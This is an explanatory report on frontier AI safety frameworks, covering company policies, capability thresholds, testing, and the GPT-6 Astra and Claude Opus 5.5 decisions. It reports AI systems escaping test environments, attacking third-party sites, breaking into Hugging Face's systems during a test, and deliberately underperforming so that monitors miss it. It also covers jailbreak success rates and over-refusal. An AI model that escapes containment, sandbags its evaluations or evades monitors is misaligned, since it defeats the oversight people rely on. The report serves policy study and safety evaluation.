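# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the growing number of companies that will need them

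## What is a frontier safety framework, and which harms is it for?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding out whether its models could cause a catastrophe and for keeping that risk acceptable. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. For a while only a handful of firms had one, and they wrote their own rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a framework as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Many more may soon need one, because other companies are gaining access to computing power that only the leaders used to have, and California now requires its large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

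### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an example. The company has kept it out of general release but lets selected organisations use it for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The frontier moves, so a model that led the field two years ago may be unremarkable today.

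Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do 10^26 operations. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company knows the figure before training starts, which makes it convenient for forecasters and lawmakers.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse requests or cut off a customer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a developer whose files have spread widely has less power to restrict access to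 the model, monitor its use or update its safeguards.

In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, but there is no agreed threshold. California's law sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* notes that the UK's National Risk Register reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore exceed California's threshold for deaths but not the UK's. The Forum, an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all have their own frameworks, also puts catastrophic damage in the tens of billions.

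A safety system is the set of measures that carry out a framework: tests, filters, monitoring, security, containment and the staff who run them. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about hacking from the model's training data. That filtering is part of a safety system, while a published promise to do it would belong in a framework.

### Three kinds of harm

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developer does not control and cannot readily stop.

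The main worry about weapons is that AI could let more people make them. A few well-resourced states can already build biological weapons, but a model that supplies the missing expertise step by step could give the same ability to a small group with little money. Anthropic's policy therefore singles out help to people with no more than, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Models may be close to this. By the time of METR's 2025 survey, OpenAI had concluded that its deep research system, without safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

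Cyberattacks raise a similar concern, and also one of scale, because one attacker with a capable model could hit several critical systems at once. Misuse of AI is better documented for cyberattacks than for weapons. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Those attacks were ordinary crime or espionage on the scale of single organisations, far less serious than a catastrophic attack on, for example, a power grid.

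Loss of control is the least settled of the three. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways it could happen. A model might act on goals it picked up in training that conflict with what its developers intended. Or AI systems might take over AI research and improve so fast that the people meant to supervise them can't keep up. In its report, the Forum called these risks entirely novel, with no established way of assessing them. They have since become a little less hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had got past security controls and attacked third-party websites, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK government's AI Security Institute. None of these incidents came near the threshold for catastrophic harm, but they show that current models can get outside the boundaries developers and testers set.

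The companies differ in how many of these risks their policies cover. The table below lists the risks in each of the twelve policies, based on METR's record. It includes "automated AI research" because that is the second of the two routes to loss of control.

| Company | Framework | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control, or a route to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research |
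| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological, chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research; misalignment |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Biological | Yes | Automated AI research; self-replication |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Biochemical | Not named | Loss of control |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Chemical, biological | Yes | No |
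| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | Malware | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | CBRN | Yes | No |

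Eleven of the twelve companies name weapons of some kind. Eight include loss of control or something that could lead to it, though only Naver and xAI use that term. Cohere is the outlier because its policy is mostly about malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are real harms but can be managed by a company in the usual way.

### Why ordinary product safety is not enough

The usual approach to product safety works well for a car or an aircraft. The maker knows what the product is for, has decades of failures to learn from, can calculate how often a part breaks, and can recall the product if something goes wrong. This approach works poorly for frontier models, which have no single use, so the maker cannot list in advance everything people will do with them. Most of the harms at issue have never happened, so there is no failure rate to calculate, and the numbers that exist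 tend to be expert guesses. Much of the danger also comes from people who are trying to cause harm and will look for ways around each safeguard, whereas aviation safety is largely about accidents.

Recalling a model after release doesn't work either, because nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a biological attack may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it. So a developer has to look for dangerous abilities before release, and sometimes before training has finished.

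Removing a dangerous ability is harder than removing a faulty part, because the ability often overlaps with a valuable one. The biology that helps to find drugs also helps to make pathogens. Moonshot's filtering appears to have reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability without eliminating it. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, though no outsider has verified these scores. The filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

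The Frontier Model Forum limits frameworks to risks that meet four conditions: the model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already offer; the harm must be severe and large; there must be a credible path to it; and it must be likely to develop quickly or be impossible to undo. People can reasonably disagree about the third condition. The Forum counts a risk as credible even if it is unlikely, and it admits that developers have only limited evidence about how such harms would come about, so a sceptic can call this speculation. The frameworks address this objection with an "if-then" rule, under which the company commits to stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have a given ability, and need not adopt them before that.

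### From one policy to twenty signatories

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put it into practice that September. Two months later, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's companion document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, recommended "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets its risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific measures for each.

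Most of those six policies were only outlines. OpenAI published a fuller one, the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, in late 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only these two companies and Anthropic had detailed policies when governments and industry met again, in Seoul.

On 21 May 2024, the first day of that summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, often known as the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, G42 and the Technology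 Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

The central promise was to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs. The signatories undertook to:

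- assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if a model reached one;
- refrain, in the extreme, from developing or deploying a model at all if no measure could keep the risk below the threshold;
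- assign people and resources to the work, and report on it publicly, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

These commitments are strong, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. They are voluntary and specify no penalty. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains why. Because of how they define frontier AI, the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, this exempts a company whose best model is a year behind the leaders, however dangerous that model may be. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the commitments as a way to build an informal consensus within the industry, and said that they could not replace regulation.

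By December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, as had Nvidia and Magic, which joined later. That month, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices; METR put both in a separate category.

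DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, never joined the Seoul commitments, but in December 2026 it published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy includes conditions under which DeepSeek would withhold a model's weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Several other large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, also never joined the Seoul commitments.

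### The document and the systems behind it

Frameworks are easy to count because they are public, but their number is a poor measure of how many companies are safe. A developer can publish a framework without having the systems it describes, and a company with no framework can still have some of them.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, described four threats in its policy, along with "illustrative" levels of ability that would call for strong safeguards. It committed to developing detailed tests for them before it deployed frontier coding models. That order is sensible for a young company, but it meant that Magic had a framework before it had the means to apply it. Larger companies have a milder version of the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller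 frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

Moonshot, by contrast, is not among METR's twelve but did filter its training data. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Zhipu, now called Z.AI, ran security reviews before publicly releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek had also been testing its models for frontier risks well before it had a public policy, if the single unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* was right.

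Outsiders cannot judge unpublished work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only nine of those results were available by launch day. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, and it acknowledged that the Chinese companies might have run tests privately. For the 813 releases with no safety disclosure at all, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tested the model.

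## What does a framework require a developer to do?

A framework sets out a routine that the developer repeats for each important model. It has eight steps:

1. Choose which risks to track, and write a threat model for each (an account of how an AI model could lead to that harm).
2. Set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.
3. Test models at set times, with enough effort to bring out their full ability.
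4. Compare the results with the thresholds.
5. Apply safeguards and security to match.
6. Decide whether to deploy the model.
7. Report the findings and the decision.
8. Review the policy itself.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow roughly this order, but they differ a good deal on where they set thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one.

### Choosing the risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule, under which the company tracks a risk closely only if it meets five conditions. Four are close to the Frontier Model Forum's: there must be a plausible route to the harm, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counts a harm as new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with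 the tools of 2021. The fifth condition is that OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved.

Weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement currently qualify. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers it is still studying, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine its own safeguards. Because a danger must be measurable to qualify, one that nobody yet knows how to test for can stay on the second list however serious it is.

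Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It uses "catastrophe" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no numerical definition. Its four thresholds cover AI that can help with known chemical or biological weapons, AI that can help with new ones, AI with enough access and trust to sabotage important work from inside, and AI that can automate research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI warned about its own model a month later.

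Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for this ability exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

### Setting the thresholds

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with little training or money make weapons, so this threshold is a good one to compare.

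| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the threshold | AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with creating known biological or chemical threats | "CBRN uplift level 1": the model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", adding expected harm on a severe scale |
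| Baseline for comparison | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company does | Keeps up its existing protections, including filters against misuse and controls against theft of the weights | Applies its "High" standard of security during development, and of misuse safeguards before release | Recommends a set level of security, and accepts a release only after a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
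| Neighbouring level | Above: help with new weapons, which extends the protections to more uses | Above: "Critical", which halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Below: a "tracked" level, for harm that is significant but not severe |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

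None of the three definitions contains a number. Evaluators have to decide what counts as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe", so two careful teams could reach different answers about the same model. The baselines do prevent OpenAI and Google DeepMind from placing a model below the threshold merely because rival chatbots already give the same help. Google DeepMind allows that argument later, when it decides whether to release the model.

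The frameworks differ more in their consequences than in their wording. OpenAI's "Critical" level is the strictest on paper, since it applies during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the same update raised the recommended security for models that cross a misuse threshold to cover disloyal staff and well-funded criminal groups as well as ordinary hackers.

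Anthropic's policy has separate columns for what the company will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. One industry-wide recommendation is that developers whose models could help design new weapons protect those models even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company stops development while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Readers therefore have to check which column a safeguard is in before treating it as a promise.

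A few companies don't follow this pattern. xAI sets its limits as scores on particular benchmarks. An outsider can check a score more easily than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but the limit is only as good as the test. Nvidia and Cohere focus on risks specific to the domain in which customers use a model, such as insecure code in Cohere's policy. That approach suits a supplier of business software better than a developer of a general-purpose model that anyone can use.

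### Testing against them

Google DeepMind describes the timing of its tests in the most detail. It does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It then checks later versions for a marked rise in general ability, and repeats the full assessment only if the rise could undermine its earlier case for release. This saves work but relies on general benchmarks to reveal changes in dangerous abilities.

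Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the real ones so that a model doesn't reach a real threshold unnoticed between assessments. Suppose the real threshold is the ability to complete an attack with ten steps. The company might set the alert threshold at five if it expects no model to get from five to ten before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the real one and draws up a response. It may also decide that the model is still far from the real threshold and move the alert threshold.

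OpenAI tests models during development as well as before release, which is necessary for its "Critical" level to have any effect. Anthropic promises less about particular tests. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong overall argument about safety. This lets Anthropic replace poor tests with better ones, but gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold it to.

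The tests also have to bring out what a model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model may look harmless when it answers one question at a time but can carry out a long task when it has a web browser, a programming environment and hours of computing time. Of the twelve policies METR surveyed, only seven had provisions on elicitation, and nine had provisions on how often to test. The policies of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had neither. Without such provisions, a company could in principle test a model once, with little effort, and still say it had followed its policy.

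### Deciding what to do with the result

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards and then judge the remaining risk. The safeguards fall into two groups: security, which protects the model's weights from theft, and deployment safeguards, which guard against misuse by users and damage by the model itself.

Google DeepMind weighs how well the safeguards stand up to attack, how many people will get the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company looking at one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic allows the same kind of argument, but if it plays a major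 part in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve.

In ordinary cases, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of the policy) make the final decision, then inform the board and the trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. Google DeepMind does not name the body that decides.

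In all these companies, the people who approve a release work for the firm that profits from it. How much this matters depends partly on the strength of the internal teams, which outsiders can find hard to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

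Anthropic's framework also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, the company must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks and disclose any changes to its safeguards since the last one. It can remove sensitive details from the public version, but at least 200 employees see the full text, which makes a misleading redaction harder to hide. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report.

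Google DeepMind makes a narrower commitment. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with. Some duties, such as reporting safety incidents to outside bodies, appear in separate documents like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Lastly, the company revises the policy. Google DeepMind updates its policy at least once a year. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board approves each change, and the company publishes a list of what changed. Frequent revision makes sense while researchers are learning quickly, but people can rely less on a commitment that could change within a month.

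### One model through every step: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the whole process. OpenAI was already tracking cyberattacks, and had defined its "Critical" level for them in April 2025. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, described this threshold as sounding extremely high, but OpenAI had a model that met it less than a year and a half later.

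On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold before it went public.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

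Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that let it run commands on the computer itself once someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The threshold refers to many critical systems, while the examples OpenAI published concern browsers and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether results on a few targets would generalise, and it took the cautious view that they would.

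Safeguards had to cover both misuse by criminals and harmful actions by Astra itself. OpenAI had already seen the second danger in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring.

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. To see whether Astra would behave as the agents had in July, the company gave it very hard hacking tasks and placed decoy systems nearby that it could attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran both models without their normal cyber safeguards,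 so these figures describe the models' tendencies, not how often customers would see such behaviour.

OpenAI then decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It set out the required safeguards and judged them sufficient in the same post, 25 days after the first warning. The decision may have been right, but OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model against it and judged the result itself.

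On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

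OpenAI reported its findings, including some unwelcome ones, in a system card and its *Safety overview* (2026). For example, monitors had more trouble following Astra's reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

OpenAI had begun the last step, reviewing the policy, before the release. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It appears not to have published the new version yet, but its practice has already changed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These documents are based on the safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries.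 OpenAI admits that it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version that the company held back to allow more time to meet its standards.

### A threshold in two parts: Claude Opus 5.5

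Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a company might split one danger into two thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers help with new ones.

The CB-1 threshold concerns someone with basic technical training who wants to make a weapon that already exists. CB-2 concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that wants to design a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Such a programme has none of the few hundred people in the world with the right expertise. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for one of those experts from design through to use.

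Anthropic uses two thresholds so that it can respond separately to models that can coach a student in making a weapon and models that could design a pandemic. With a single threshold, it would have to treat both kinds of model as equally dangerous, or apply no safeguards until a model could do both. At CB-1, it maintains filters, checks on trusted users and protection against theft. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a new weapon. The industry-wide recommendation increases more between the two thresholds, to safeguards that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to defeat.

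The two parts of the Opus 5.5 decision also require different evidence. Testers can show that a model has reached CB-1 by observing it give the help in question, but they have to infer that it has not reached CB-2 from not seeing CB-2 capabilities in their tests.

### Why it is hard to show that an ability is absent

The main technical weakness of this approach is that a model can fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. If a model builds a working attack on a browser, it has that ability, and nobody needs to run the test again. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon. The model may also have failed on purpose.

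Chance can mislead testers too. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 50 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A team that tries 20 times has about a 67% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 200 times has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The team could therefore report no sign of an ability that the attacker would probably find in the same model.

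Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in testing, so it errs on the side of caution. It makes an exception for automated AI research, because it doubts that anyone else will try much harder than Google does and because it can check whether its own research is speeding up.

Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluators to find a method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. That requires them to notice it first. In tests, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules, so the result is no evidence that Astra cheated on its real evaluations.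 But a low score from a model this capable is now weaker evidence than it used to be. Astra's perfect record with the decoy systems is also weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test could have left them alone for that reason.

This weakens findings that a model falls below a threshold, such as the finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2. It doesn't cast doubt on the finding that Astra reached the Critical level, because a model can't fake a working attack. Weapons capabilities are also harder to test because nobody can safely or legally run the decisive experiment. Testers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or harmless tasks that need similar skills, and then argue about how much the results reveal.

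Developers can act once they can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did on 7 August. This sensibly requires them to show that the model lacks the ability if they want to avoid restrictions, although it will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily.

OpenAI has also proposed a way to rely less on tests for particular dangerous skills, which developers have to guess in advance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to adopt shared limits on general capability, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before a model passes each limit. Companies would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity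 figures, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem seems serious, because much of recent models' capability comes from such reasoning.

### Who checks the developer?

Because so much depends on judgement, it matters whether anyone outside the company can examine the evidence. The frameworks themselves require little outside review. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". Anthropic has more detailed rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its conclusions or redactions.

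But this review is compulsory only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits from its public version information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but a decision like the one on Opus 5.5 and CB-2 does not trigger one by itself. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were sound.

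After the incidents of summer 2026, the companies promised more. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do likewise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

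- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

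Depending on the task, they can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Evaluators who only test a finished model before its release see much less. Training data, for instance, can show whether OpenAI accidentally rewarded a model for deception, which would be very hard to work out from the model's answers.

Critics accept that the work is useful but say it falls short of the pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx was concerned about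 access to employees because they are the people who can tell an evaluator what it has missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the publication terms that Apollo announced for its team of six, who will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

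These terms should make it difficult for OpenAI to hide a bad result on any of the questions it has agreed to. They offer less protection against problems that nobody thought to list, and informal conversations with staff would help most with those. The evaluators only assess and report, so OpenAI still decides whether to train or release a model.

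## What safety systems must exist behind the document?

A developer needs eight kinds of safeguard to support its safety framework. It has to filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run separate classifiers on requests and answers. It also has to check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and protect the model's weights from theft. Finally, it has to contain its own AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) during training and testing, and respond quickly when something goes wrong. Each safeguard has known weaknesses, so developers combine them, an approach called defence in depth.

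### Limiting what the model knows and what it will do

Data filtering removes dangerous material before a model can learn from it. Developers search the training data with keyword filters and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories. A user can't easily talk a model into revealing something it never learned, even if someone outside the company obtains the weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research for governments, found that filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

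The main drawback of filtering training data is that it makes the model less useful, since dangerous knowledge overlaps with valuable knowledge. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a company that finds a gap afterwards must either retrain the model or rely on other safeguards.

Gaps are likely because the datasets are too large to check completely. A model may also combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer, or a user may supply the missing knowledge. Developers have instead tried to remove knowledge after training, a method called unlearning, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it.

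Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. The company shows the model examples of good refusals, then rewards the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. This stops most people who simply ask for something dangerous, and it adds little to the cost of running the model. If the company overdoes it, the model also refuses ordinary questions from students and security staff.

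This layer is fragile because the ability is still there. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. Attackers also get around refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers using specially written inputs still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries, although the rate had been falling. That is about 7% per try if each try is independent and has the same chance of success. These figures cover models released up to July 2025, and newer ones may do better.

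### Screening requests and answers

A developer can also run a classifier alongside the main model to block dangerous exchanges, so an attacker has to get past both. Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and they only work while the developer controls the servers that run the model.

In a test, Anthropic's first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works for most dangerous questions in a field.

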